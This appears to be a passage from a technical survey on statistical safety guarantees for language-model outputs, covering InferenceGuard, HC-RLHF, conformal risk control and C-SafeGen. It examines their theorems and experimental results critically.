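To train the critic, Ji and colleagues had the language model write five responses to each training prompt and scored them with the cost and reward models. The critic learned to predict those outcomes from the partial responses, so its predictions reflect what the language model would write without guidance. A careful search might still find an acceptable way to complete a partial response that the critic rejects.

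One theorem in the paper justifies working with activations. If the activations contain everything that determines the costs and the next state, the best policy based on them is also the best one for the text. This premise is reasonable because the activations include a stored record of every earlier token. But the theorem assumes an exact solution, and a trained critic makes mistakes.

The search itself builds a response of up to 128 tokens in blocks of 32. In the main experiments it worked like this:

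1. The program samples 128 continuations, called beams, each 32 tokens long.
2. It gives a beam the penalty n if the beam has used up its budget, or if the critic puts its chance of finishing within the budget at 50% or less. Other beams get a score based on their task cost.
3. If no beam passes, the program samples once more. This time it sharply lowers the probability of any token that appeared at the same position in a failed beam, which forces the model to try something different.
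4. It keeps the best 32 beams and extends them with the next block.

At the end, the program scores the finished beams with the actual cost and reward models and returns the best one. A version without the critic rejects a beam only when the tracker shows that its budget has run out.

### Results on two language models

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgements from the team behind Safe RLHF. They used two models with seven billion parameters each. Alpaca-7B has had no safety training, while Beaver-7B-v3 went through three rounds of Safe RLHF. A response counted as safe if its cumulative cost was within the budget of 10.

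The paper compares InferenceGuard with adapted versions of several other methods. Best-of-N draws N responses and keeps one. The tracker versions of best-of-N and beam search penalise exceeding the cost budget in the same way as InferenceGuard, but beam search does not learn from its failed beams. ARGS picks each token separately using a score, which comes from the cost model in the version below.

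| Model and method | Within budget | Average reward | Average cost | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B alone | 29.47% | 6.15 | 1.33 | 1.1 |
| Best-of-500 with tracker | 65.74% | 7.78 | 0.42 | 145 |
| Beam search with tracker, 128 beams | 58.89% | 8.29 | 0.64 | 39 |
| ARGS with cost model | 81.6% | 0.19 | −2.21 | 78 |
| InferenceGuard without critic | 88.14% | 7.08 | −0.63 | 65 |
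| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | −1.01 | 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 alone | 75.89% | 5.83 | −2.89 | 1.2 |
| Best-of-200 with tracker | 97.76% | 9.01 | −2.98 | 58 |
| Beam search with tracker, 128 beams | 97.36% | 10.31 | −2.94 | 39 |
| ARGS with cost model | 98.4% | 0.01 | −3.27 | 90 |
| InferenceGuard without critic | 99.7% | 10.26 | −2.96 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 100% | 10.27 | −2.94 | 39 |

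On Alpaca, beam search with a tracker gets 58.89% of responses within the budget, while InferenceGuard without the critic gets 88.14% with the same number of beams. The main difference between them is the second round of sampling, which probably accounts for most of the 29-point gain. Adding the critic raises the rate by only another three points. On Beaver, ordinary beam search with a tracker was already close to the top score.

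InferenceGuard is slow. It took 65 times as long as Alpaca alone and more than 30 times as long as Beaver alone, on V100 graphics processors, which were already old in 2025.

The second round may also affect the writing. Asked how to cause economic panic with a cyberattack, Alpaca with InferenceGuard and the critic refused, but in stilted English: "this type conversation might have dangerous implications towards reality". Forcing the model away from its usual words could well cause this. ARGS gave a worse answer to the same question, which began "There has yet, to date, been nobody who has demonstrated any knowledge" and never made a point. Text like this can stay within a safety budget, which explains why ARGS has a safety rate of 81.6% but a reward close to zero.

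The comparison also shows that a method can have a lower average safety cost yet keep fewer responses within the budget. Ji and colleagues ran a version of best-of-500 that minimises task cost plus five times the safety cost, much like the penalties in the previous section. On Alpaca, its average safety cost was −1.27, compared with 0.42 for best-of-500 with a tracker, but 52.17% of its responses were within the budget, compared with 65.74% for the tracker version. With the fixed weight, making an already safe response safer still improves its score, whereas the tracker only penalises responses that exceed the budget.

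### How much the 100% shows

The same cost model is used to guide the search and to judge whether the result is safe. The 100% therefore means that the search reliably found responses that this model scores as safe. Those responses could still be harmful in ways the cost model doesn't detect. The rewards have the same problem, because the reward model used to score the responses also helped select them.

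The cost model may be too strict here. On its own, Beaver goes over the budget on 24% of prompts, but human annotators judged only 2.45% of responses harmful after three rounds of Safe RLHF. The prompts were different, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is wide. Many of the responses that InferenceGuard replaced may have been harmless.

Ji and colleagues say the dataset has 3,400 test samples, but they do not say how many they ran. They can't have run one response to each of the 3,400, because no whole number out of 3,400 rounds to 91.04%. A test of 759 prompts fits much better: 691 out of 759 is 91.04%, 669 out of 759 is 88.14%, and most of the other rates also match, although the 29.47% for Alpaca alone does not.

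If there were 759 independent prompts, the 3/m rule gives an upper limit of 3/759, or about 0.4%, on Beaver's failure rate, so the test is compatible with one response in 250 going over the budget. Even with all 3,400 prompts, the limit would be about 0.09%. Both limits apply only to prompts like those in the test. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety measures, to future work.

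This test also doesn't show whether the critic made Beaver any safer. A score of 99.7% on 759 prompts means two failures, and a system with that true failure rate would get a perfect score about 14% of the time by luck.

### Why the theorem allows a safety rate of 91%

The InferenceGuard paper proves its own version of the *Sauté RL* theorem in nearly the same way. It describes the best policy as safe "with probability approaching one or almost surely", but the proof establishes a probability of exactly one. About 9% of the responses on Alpaca still exceeded the budget, which is possible because the program does not satisfy some of the theorem's premises.

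Most importantly, the theorem is about the best of all possible policies, which InferenceGuard only approximates. The program searches a limited number of beams, discards most of them after each block, and relies on the critic's estimates for the rest. If at least one finished beam is within the budget, the program returns a safe one, provided the penalty is larger than that beam's task cost. If none is, every beam gets the same penalty and the program still returns one of them, because the pseudocode contains no other option. After the last round of sampling, the search continues with whatever beams it has.

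This probably accounts for nearly all of the 9%. A little of it could come from the discount factor γ, which Ji and colleagues set to 0.999 for the critic. If the search used the same value, a cost at the end of a 128-token response would count for 88% of its full size, and a response could pass with an undiscounted total of up to 11.4.

The theorem also assumes that a safe response exists. This usually holds, since a polite refusal is a possible response to any prompt, but finding a safe response is harder. If the language model gives a response within the budget with probability q, then N independent draws all fail with probability (1 − q)^N. For q = 1% and N = 128, this is 28%. It shrinks towards zero as N grows but never reaches it, so "probability approaching one" would accurately describe this kind of search.

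The best-of-N results suggest that q was tiny for many prompts. Best-of-500 with a tracker failed on 34% of prompts, whereas it would almost never fail if every prompt had the average q of 29%. If the method chose a response within the budget whenever it had one, then Alpaca produced none in 500 attempts for about a third of the prompts. At q = 1%, that would happen for fewer than one prompt in a hundred. InferenceGuard succeeded on many of these difficult prompts because it can intervene partway through a response and steer the model towards words it would rarely produce.

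Sampling more candidates may not lead to the best response either. Pandit and colleagues point out that choosing the best of N candidates leads to the optimal response, as N grows, only if the original model can produce it and the reward and cost models are accurate.

The remaining premise is that costs are nonnegative, though the proof that a policy with a finite penalised cost is safe needs this only for task costs. Here those are negative, because they are rewards with the sign reversed and the average rewards are positive. If the rewards have an upper limit, this is easy to fix by adding a large enough constant to every task cost.

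Negative safety costs are a bigger problem. Ji and colleagues argue that it is natural to assume safety costs are at least zero, and their search relies on a tracker that only goes down. Yet most of the average costs in their results are negative. Suppose twenty harmless tokens cost −3 each. With γ = 1, they would raise the tracker from 10 to 70, leaving ample room for a harmful passage with a cost of 60. The total would still be within the budget, so the guarantee would hold despite the harmful passage. Peng and colleagues found the same kind of offsetting in Safe RLHF, but here it would occur within a single response.

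The published averages and safety rates also appear to be computed from different quantities. Alpaca alone exceeded a cost of 10 on 70.53% of prompts. If no cost were negative, the average would be at least 7.05, but the reported average is 1.33. If both figures described the same costs, the other 29.47% of responses would need an average cost of about −19 or lower. More likely, the average cost is the cost model's score for a whole response, while the safety rate uses a sum over tokens, perhaps with negative values set to zero. Ji and colleagues do not explain the conversion.

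The conversion determines how strict the budget is. For whole responses, zero separates safe from harmful, so a budget of 10 would allow almost any response, but for a sum over a hundred tokens the same budget could be very strict.

### Returning a refusal instead

A refusal filter like the one in the painkiller example would raise the 91% to 100%. The search would run as before, and the program would replace any result that scored above d with a fixed refusal, such as "I can't help with that". As long as the refusal scores at most d, this gives a sure guarantee. It does not require nonnegative costs, an accurate critic, an infinite penalty or an exact solution. The cost model may score the same refusal differently after different prompts, so the program should check its score each time. If a refusal fails the check, the program can try another one or return nothing. InferenceGuard already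 scores its finished beams, so the fallback would add almost no computing time.

The same fallback works without any search. Alpaca could generate a single response in about a second, and the program could replace it with the refusal whenever it was over the budget. This system would also be within the budget 100% of the time, but it would refuse on 70.53% of prompts, compared with 8.96% with InferenceGuard. On Beaver, InferenceGuard would reduce the refusal rate in the test from 24.11% to zero.

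Once there is a fallback, the safety rate no longer distinguishes a good system from a bad one, because a program that refuses every request also scores 100%. The second half of the theorem adds that the best policy has the lowest expected task cost, which here means the highest expected reward, among all policies that stay within the budget. The fallback guarantees safety according to the cost model, and the search is meant to make refusals rare and the other responses good.

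We can't tell from the theorem how close InferenceGuard comes to that ideal. The best evidence is the average reward, which rose from 5.83 to 10.27 on Beaver and from 6.15 to 6.81 on Alpaca. On Alpaca, beam search with a tracker had a higher reward, 8.29, but exceeded the budget far more often. A fair comparison would require giving both systems the same fallback and asking people how useful the responses were, which Ji and colleagues did not do.

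Refusals also sacrifice more helpfulness on some prompts than on others. Several of the paper's examples ask for help with something harmful, such as manipulating a market or destroying someone's confidence. InferenceGuard mostly responds to these with refusals or warnings, so using a stock refusal instead would lose little. It would lose much more on an ordinary medical or legal question that the cost model wrongly flags. Such errors may be common, judging by the false alarms that Pandit and colleagues found in the Safe RLHF cost model.

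### From "ensures" to "aims to"

The claims about InferenceGuard became more cautious over time. Ji and colleagues posted the first two versions of the paper on 3 and 5 February 2025. The early abstract describes an approach that "ensures" safe responses almost surely, and the introduction calls this the first guarantee of its kind for the text itself.

The revised abstract improves on the early one in two ways. The approach now "aims to" generate safe responses almost surely, since "ensures" would be inconsistent with a system that exceeded its budget on 9% of Alpaca's responses. The revision also adds that the formal guarantees hold "w.r.t. the given cost model", which makes clear that "safe" means a score within the budget.

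The 2026 version in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* also has a new title, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. The added "On" makes it sound less like a claim that the problem has been solved.

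## HC-RLHF: high confidence that average cost is low

InferenceGuard tries to keep every response within a budget. HC-RLHF ("HC" for "high-confidence"), which Chittepu and colleagues published in June 2025, instead limits the average cost, as Safe RLHF does. Because training relies on samples, Safe RLHF can produce a model that appears to meet the limit when its true average cost is above it. HC-RLHF therefore tests the finished model on data held back from training, and releases it only if the test gives strong evidence that the true average is low enough.

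HC-RLHF is based on the Seldonian framework, a general approach to building learning algorithms with safety limits. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) named the framework after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

### The Seldonian framework

The user of a Seldonian algorithm supplies a function g, which is above zero when a model behaves unacceptably, and a tolerance δ. The designer must build the algorithm so that

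Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data and a(D) is the model that the algorithm returns. The data are the only random quantity in this formula. Thomas and colleagues explain that it makes no sense to ask for the probability that one particular model is acceptable. It either is or isn't, so the probability is 0 or 1. The 1 − δ instead describes how the algorithm performs over repeated draws of the data.

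Seldonian algorithms choose a single candidate model with one part of the data and test it on another. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". Choosing among all the models that look acceptable at 95% confidence would be simpler, but it can go badly wrong when there are many candidates. Suppose 1,000 candidates are all slightly over the limit, and each has a 5% chance of looking acceptable by luck. About 50 of them will, and the algorithm will return one of those.

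In one demonstration, Thomas and colleagues had algorithms adjust insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. A conventional algorithm often proposed changes that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did this in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

### The steps of HC-RLHF

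In HC-RLHF, g is the mean cost over prompts and responses minus a threshold, or E[C(x,y)] − τ. The algorithm has four steps:

1. It splits the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
2. It trains a candidate model to be as helpful as possible while keeping (mean cost) + K × (standard deviation of cost) at or below τ.
3. The candidate responds to the prompts in the safety set. The cost model scores the responses, and the algorithm computes an upper confidence bound U on the mean cost.
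4. If U ≤ τ, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The limit in step 2 is deliberately pessimistic, because a model that has trained on some data tends to look safer on that data than it really is. The size of the margin is

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√m,

where B is the number of responses in a training batch, m is the size of the safety set, and t is a factor from Student's t distribution, about 1.28 when δ = 0.1. The experiments had a safety set of 4,000. If B was 128, the number of responses that the team's four processors handled at once, then K is about 0.5. The candidate has to aim for a mean cost half a standard deviation below the threshold, although the safety test itself requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations. HC-RLHF therefore trains under a much stricter limit than Safe RLHF does at the same τ. The limit also discourages costs that vary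 widely, which a limit on the mean alone does not.

(The published pseudocode compares the bound with zero instead of τ. This is presumably a slip, because it would make the test too lenient for negative thresholds.)

### Why an unsafe model rarely passes

The algorithm fails only if it returns a candidate whose true mean cost is above τ, since "No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition. It returns a candidate only if U ≤ τ, so a failure requires U to be below the true mean. A valid upper bound falls below the true mean with probability at most δ, so the algorithm returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ, whatever candidate the training produces. This argument works only if the safety set had no influence on the candidate, which is why the data is split.

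The theorem limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe model, but not what share of the returned models are unsafe. Suppose δ = 0.1 and training always produces a candidate whose average cost is barely over the threshold. About nine runs in ten end with "No Solution Found", and the tenth returns a model. Every returned model is unsafe, yet the guarantee holds. A developer whose model has passed therefore can't conclude that it has a 90% chance of being safe. Rerunning the algorithm until a model passes increases the risk. In this example, ten runs with fresh data would return at least one unsafe model 65% of the time.

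Treating "No Solution Found" as safe also needs care. Thomas and colleagues intend it for cases where the developer already has an acceptable system and can keep using it. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a developer might go back to the base model, but the base model may exceed the threshold too, and the theorem does not cover it. Prinster and colleagues note that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns, whereas their own method, conformal policy control, can take an unsafe model from elsewhere and restrict it until its expected loss is within the tolerance.

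### A worked safety test

Suppose the threshold is 0 and the safety set gives 400 responses with a mean cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 4. The bound that HC-RLHF uses in its experiments comes from Student's t-test:

U = (sample mean) + t × (standard deviation)/√m.

At δ = 0.1 this gives −0.5 + 1.28 × 4/20 = −0.24, so the candidate passes. At δ = 0.01, t rises to 2.34 and U to −0.03, so the candidate still passes, but narrowly. At δ = 0.001, U is +0.12 and the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

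This candidate passes at 99% confidence even though a large share of its responses may be harmful. If the costs follow a bell curve with this mean and standard deviation, 45% of them are above zero. A larger safety set would make the estimate of the mean more precise but would not change that share.

### Student's t and Hoeffding's bound

Student's bound is exact only if the sample mean follows a normal distribution. For large samples this is usually a good approximation, however the individual costs are distributed, but it can fail when harm is rare and severe. Suppose 99.9% of a model's responses have a cost of −0.01 and the rest have a cost of +20. The true mean is about +0.01, just over a threshold of 0, so the model is unsafe. A test with 400 responses has a 67% chance of containing none of the high-cost ones. The sample then has a mean of −0.01 and no variation, so the model passes,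 even though at δ = 0.1 an unsafe model should pass at most 10% of the time. With 4,000 responses this model would pass only about 2% of the time, but a rarer fault could still go undetected.

Hoeffding's inequality, which Chittepu and colleagues offer as an alternative, does not assume a normal distribution. It requires only that every cost lie between two known limits a and b:

U = (sample mean) + (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

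The margin is much wider, however, because the formula does not use the observed standard deviation and has to hold for the worst distribution within the limits. The table shows the upper bounds for the worked example if costs lie between −20 and +20. The last column assumes that a larger sample has the same mean. A candidate passes if its bound is at most 0.

| δ | Student's t, 400 responses | Hoeffding, 400 responses | Hoeffding, 10,000 responses |
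|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.24 | +1.65 | −0.07 |
| 0.01 | −0.03 | +2.53 | +0.11 |
| 0.001 | +0.12 | +3.22 | +0.24 |

To pass at δ = 0.1 with the same mean and standard deviation, the candidate would need 107 responses under Student's bound and 7,369 under Hoeffding's. Hoeffding's bound also requires the cost model's scores to have known limits, and a neural network that can output any number has none. A developer could cap the scores at 20, but the guarantee would then apply to the mean of the capped scores, which may hide a few responses with far higher costs.

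In 2019, Thomas and colleagues defined an algorithm as "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions, and gave Student's t-test as an example. They said researchers should not relabel such an algorithm as Seldonian by assuming that the data are normal. The HC-RLHF theorem does assume normality, although Philip Thomas is an author of both papers. By the 2019 definition, the version of HC-RLHF used in the experiments is quasi-Seldonian, and its 1 − δ confidence level is approximate.

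### What the experiments measured

Chittepu and colleagues trained three open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. To check the guarantee directly, they ran the whole algorithm 30 times on the smallest, Qwen2-1.5B, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. Each run used 1,000 examples resampled from the available data. Every candidate passed its safety test and had a mean cost within the threshold on a large separate data set.

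With no failures in 30 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%, just under the 10% that δ allows. But the runs resampled the same data, so they probably varied less than runs with fresh data would. The experiment also provides little evidence about the safety test, because the pessimistic limit used in training was enough to keep unsafe candidates from reaching it. A harder trial would run the test on candidates with mean costs slightly above the threshold and count how many passed.

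Another experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five thresholds, using Llama-3.2-3B and 72,000 training examples. Each entry in the table is the result of a single run:

| Threshold τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF: mean cost within τ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| HC-RLHF: mean cost within τ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The results fit how the two methods work. Safe RLHF targets the threshold itself, so a small error can leave its model's average cost above it, whereas HC-RLHF targets a value well below the threshold. A developer might get a similar benefit by lowering Safe RLHF's threshold, but would not know in advance how far to lower it. HC-RLHF does not fully remove that uncertainty, since its margin depends on the multipliers 4 and 2, which Chittepu and colleagues chose because they worked well in practice. Safe RLHF also lacks HC-RLHF's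 held-out test, which could be added to almost any training method.

Between 97% and 99% of the HC-RLHF models' responses had costs on the safe side of zero, so the cost model classified 1% to 3% as harmful. These figures are hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost models only on comparisons between pairs of responses, so a cost of zero does not reliably separate safe responses from harmful ones.

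Comparisons with an outside judge avoid this problem. The team calls the judge GPT-4, but the model used was GPT-4o-mini. On 100 test prompts, the judge rated the HC-RLHF version of Llama more harmless than the Safe RLHF version 46 times and less harmless 29 times, with 25 ties. Two equally harmless models would produce a gap at least this wide about 6% of the time. HC-RLHF's lead in helpfulness was clearer, at 55 wins to 30. A stricter cost limit cannot raise the best achievable reward, so this lead probably comes from another difference in how the two models were trained.

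The theorem, too, is about the learned cost model's scores, not harm as people would judge it. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) addresses a related problem with an algorithm, POSTPI, that also uses a safety test and gives high-confidence guarantees about performance without direct knowledge of the true reward.

### When the prompts change

Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the prompts users send follow the same distribution as the training prompts. They warn that language changes over time, that harmful prompts may become more common, and that users may reword requests to evade detection.

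A small change in the mix of prompts can make the same model unsafe by this definition. Suppose ordinary prompts lead to a mean cost of −1, attack prompts lead to a mean cost of +20, and the threshold is 0. If 1% of prompts are attacks, the overall mean is −0.79 and the model is safe. The mean rises above 0 once attacks make up more than about 5% of prompts.

Other researchers have extended the Seldonian framework to some changes of this kind. Prinster and colleagues mention a 2022 method by Giguere and others whose guarantees still hold when the make-up of the population differs between training and use. HC-RLHF does not include such an extension.

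### Confidence in the average and safety of each response

HC-RLHF's guarantee does not imply an almost-sure guarantee about responses. The candidate in the worked test passes at 99% confidence even though 45% of its responses have a cost above zero. Setting δ to a billionth would not help, because δ is the chance that the algorithm returns a model whose average cost is too high, not the share of responses that may be harmful. Chittepu and colleagues write in the LARA paper that HC-RLHF replaces the expectation constraint with a high-confidence guarantee, which is a little misleading because the guarantee is still about an expectation.

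An almost-sure guarantee does not imply HC-RLHF's guarantee either, partly because the budget and the threshold can differ. If the budget is 10 and every response has a cost of 9, the model is almost surely within budget, but its mean cost is far above a threshold of 0. When the budget and threshold are equal, limiting the cost of every response is stricter than limiting the mean cost, as Peng and colleagues note.

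Even when the limits are equal, an almost-sure guarantee may cover one finished model, whereas HC-RLHF's covers the models that an algorithm would return from other data sets. Suppose an algorithm uses today's data to produce a model that never exceeds the budget, but for a quarter of all possible data sets it would produce a model whose average cost is too high. Today's model has an almost-sure guarantee, but the algorithm does not meet the Seldonian requirement at δ = 0.1. It would meet the requirement if it gave every model it returned a filter with a budget no higher than τ, because the probability of returning an unsafe model would then be zero.

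*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes some of the HC-RLHF researchers, argues that limits on expected cost, including HC-RLHF's, can overlook rare catastrophes. Its alternative, RAD, ranks the responses of the new model and of the starting model from least to most costly and compares the two lists rank by rank. It adds up the reductions in cost and requires the total to reach a target. If every rank has equal weight, large reductions among the harmless responses can still meet the target while the worst responses get worse. Developers can prevent this by giving weight only to the most costly responses.

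In tests on Qwen2.5-3B, the version of RAD that did this kept the learned cost on the safe side of zero for 97% of its responses, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the starting model. The same kind of cost model was used both in training and to score the results. GPT-4o-mini also compared responses to HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The same version of RAD beat Safe RLHF on 28.6% of these prompts and lost on 24.9%, a gap well within the variation between training runs. RAD pays more attention to the worst responses, but it has no counterpart to HC-RLHF's held-out test, so it gives no stated confidence that the finished model meets its target.

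## Calibrated risk limits: C-SafeGen, chance-constrained inference and conformal risk control

HC-RLHF trains a new model and tests it before release. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter its responses, but must then decide how strict the filter should be. Conformal risk control, a statistical method from 2022, uses labelled examples to find the most permissive filter whose average loss on future responses stays within a chosen limit.

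### How conformal risk control sets a threshold

Take a filter that releases a response if its cost C(x,y) is below a threshold and otherwise refuses. The developer collects calibration data, in this case n responses that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The loss is 1 if the filter releases a harmful response and 0 in every other case, including refusals. The developer then picks the highest threshold for which

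(total loss on the calibration data + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the limit on the average loss. The extra 1 stands for the next response, which nobody has labelled yet. The formula assumes the worst about it, namely that it is harmful and gets through.

A theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) then guarantees that the expected loss on the next response is at most α. This holds even if the cost model is poor, though the filter will then refuse more often. The theorem assumes that the calibration responses and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this assumption, but it fails when the calibration prompts are ordinary and the next one comes from an attacker who has studied the filter.

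The proof compares the real developer with a hypothetical one who can also see the label of the next response. The hypothetical developer sets the threshold so that the average loss over all n + 1 responses is at most α. By exchangeability, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the new one, so its expected loss is also at most α. The real developer assumes the new response has the maximum possible loss, so their threshold is at least as strict. A stricter threshold never raises the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

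The last step fails for some losses. For example, a stricter filter can raise the share of harmful responses among those released, because the additional responses it removes may all be harmless. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) warns that the original rule can fail arbitrarily badly in such cases. It proves a guarantee for stable algorithms, meaning those whose results stay close to those of a reference algorithm that meets the limit when run on the full data.

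### A threshold from 1,000 labelled responses

Suppose annotators label 1,000 responses and find 100 of them harmful. If α is 1%, the filter may release k harmful responses as long as (k + 1)/1001 ≤ 0.01, so k can be at most 9. The program sorts the harmful responses by cost and sets the threshold at the tenth lowest, say −2. If 700 of the 1,000 responses have a cost below −2, the filter would have released 691 harmless responses and 9 harmful ones.

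The 1% limit applies to all prompts, and refusals count as successes. Of the 700 released responses, 1.3% are harmful. If a filter refused nine prompts in ten, a 1% limit would allow up to 10% of the released answers to be harmful. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss of this type for a gate that releases a language model's answer, withholds it or passes it on for further handling. An answer adds to the loss only if the gate releases it and a separate check has flagged it.

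That separate check can be slow or expensive, because the system needs it only during calibration. Human annotators can provide the labels, so the limit can apply to harm as they judge it, even though the filter uses only the scores.

The limit α must be at least 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of labeled responses in the calibration set, so a limit of one in a million requires about a million labels. With 1,000 responses, a limit of 0.1% requires a threshold that releases none of the harmful ones. A limit of 0.05% is below 1/1001, so the only option is to refuse every prompt.

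### An average over calibration sets, or confidence in one of them

As with conformal policy control, the 1% limit applies to the average over calibration sets and new responses, but the developer has only one calibration set. If the responses are independent and no two have the same score, the true rate of harmful releases is above 1% for 46% of possible calibration sets, and above about 1.6% for 5% of them.

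*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines a stronger guarantee with two numbers. With probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data, the true average loss of the chosen filter is at most α. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) achieves this by comparing an upper confidence bound with α, much as the Seldonian safety test does. In the example, a developer who wants 95% confidence in the 1% limit has to lower the threshold until the filter releases at most four of the harmful calibration responses:

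| Harmful calibration responses released | (k + 1)/1001 | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.0% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 3% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.004% |

One system can use both guarantees. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, uses the expected-loss rule to limit invented statements, which depend on a single threshold. Omissions depend on two settings, whose combinations have no simple order from permissive to strict. To limit omissions, *CARE* uses Learn-Then-Test, which accepts a combination only if a statistical test on the data rejects the hypothesis that it is too risky.

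### Several limits at once

In *MultiRisk*, Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2026) extend the expected-loss rule to a chain of filters, each with its own score, threshold and reaction. For example, the first might refuse if a response looks unsafe, and the second might add a warning if the model seems uncertain. The first filter to fire decides what the user sees. Joshi and colleagues prove that the average loss of every filter stays within its own budget and, under further conditions, falls short of that budget by only a fraction of order 1/n. They tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF with two safety limits and one limit on uncertainty, and each measured risk was close to its target.

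Each budget limits a filter's loss, which counts only when the filter fires. In the paper's introductory example, this loss is the inconvenience of a refusal, so the budget limits how often the system refuses. The algorithm minimises the cost of responses that pass every filter but sets no limit on it. Thresholds so high that no filter ever fired would meet every budget.

### C-SafeGen

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) calibrates a system that corrects a response while writing it. A guardrail model, which classifies text as safe or as one of several kinds of unsafe, checks the response at the end of each claim (roughly a sentence). If the score for "safe" does not exceed the score for every unsafe category by a set margin, the system deletes the claim and samples another. If new samples keep failing, the system alters the language model's stored activations, for instance by adding random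 noise, so that the model produces different text.

The cost of a response is R(x,y) = 1 − (the guardrail's probability that it is safe). From N calibration prompts, the system computes an upper limit r̂ and certifies that

P(R ≤ r̂) ≥ 1−δ.

The proof shows only that the mean of R is at most r̂ with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data, although the guarantee looks like a chance constraint on single responses. As with HC-RLHF, a large share of single responses can still exceed the limit.

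There are two ways to compute r̂, and the system uses whichever gives the smaller value. Let R̂ be the average risk on the calibration data. The first method is a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality. It finds the r above R̂ that solves

R̂ ln(R̂/r) + (1 − R̂) ln((1 − R̂)/(1 − r)) = ln(1/δ)/N.

The second method uses Bentkus's inequality. It finds the r at which a binomial variable with N trials and success probability r is at most N × R̂ with probability δ/e, where e is about 2.718. For N = 1,000, R̂ = 5% and δ = 5%, the first method gives about 6.9% and the second about 6.6%, compared with 8.9% from the ordinary Hoeffding bound. Choosing the smaller value does not increase the chance of error, because for any given true risk, each bound is too low only when R̂ falls below some cut-off. The smaller bound is therefore too low only when R̂ falls below the higher of the two cut-offs.

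Developers usually want to compare many configurations, such as different margins for the guardrail, and the more they compare, the more likely it is that a bad one passes by luck. C-SafeGen applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of configurations. With 20 configurations and δ = 5%, each has to pass at 0.25%, and the total chance of certifying a bad one is at most 5%. Kang and colleagues prove this for independent tests, but the correction also works when the tests share the same calibration prompts. The correction makes each test harder to pass. With 1,000 prompts, the ordinary Hoeffding margin would grow from 3.9 to 5.5 percentage points.

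Kang and colleagues tested C-SafeGen on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two collections of harmful requests, using Llama models with 8 and 13 billion parameters. They added strings of characters to the requests, optimised to break each model's safety training. The measured average risk stayed below r̂, and C-SafeGen had the lowest risk of the methods compared. When the target risk was 10%, every certified configuration stayed below it on test data, and stricter margins gave lower and steadier risks. C-SafeGen took about 7 seconds per response, or under 5 with stored computations, while choosing the safest of ten responses took over 40 seconds.

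The risks in these results are a guardrail model's own scores, so they don't measure how often people would find the responses harmful. Because the program can compute these scores as it runs, a refusal filter could keep R within 10% for every response without any calibration data. Calibration is more useful when the program can't compute the loss at the time, for example when the loss is a human judgement.

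Another theorem in the paper is wrong. It states that deleting and resampling claims yields exactly the original model's distribution, restricted to responses that the guardrail approves. For example, a model might open with claim A or claim B equally often, and the guardrail might approve both openings, every continuation of A and one in ten continuations of B. In the restricted distribution, 91% of responses would then open with A. But the program keeps an approved opening and resamples only what follows, so half of its responses would open with A. The error does not affect r̂, because the calibration data come from the program itself.

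### Why an average over prompts does not protect each prompt

All the limits so far are averages over prompts, so a system can meet a 1% limit even if one prompt in a hundred always leads to harm. More calibration data would only confirm the 1% average. One labelled response per prompt isn't enough to estimate how often a particular prompt fails.

One remedy is to predict the risk of each prompt from similar prompts. *ReCIRC* (2026) estimates how the risk of each input changes with the threshold, and adjusts the filter accordingly. Its guarantee on average risk holds however inaccurate these estimates are, but the risk for individual inputs comes close to the target only if the estimates are accurate.

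The other remedy is to test each prompt separately when it arrives. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, does this for false or otherwise invalid answers. For a given prompt, the chance of an invalid answer must be at most ε. The program draws answers one at a time, and an automatic verifier checks each one. After n draws, the program computes the share of invalid answers and a margin

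r_n = √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)).

If the share plus the margin is at most ε, the program certifies the prompt and returns the next answer it draws. If the share minus the margin is above ε, it marks the prompt as unable to meet the limit and returns no answer. It also returns no answer if it reaches a maximum number of draws before either condition is met. Checking after every draw creates more opportunities for a wrong decision by chance, so the margin is wider than it would be for a single check.

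Mohandas ran this on Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, with ε = 40%, δ = 5% and at most 40 draws. The easy questions had well-known answers, but many of the hard ones, such as those about future events, had none.

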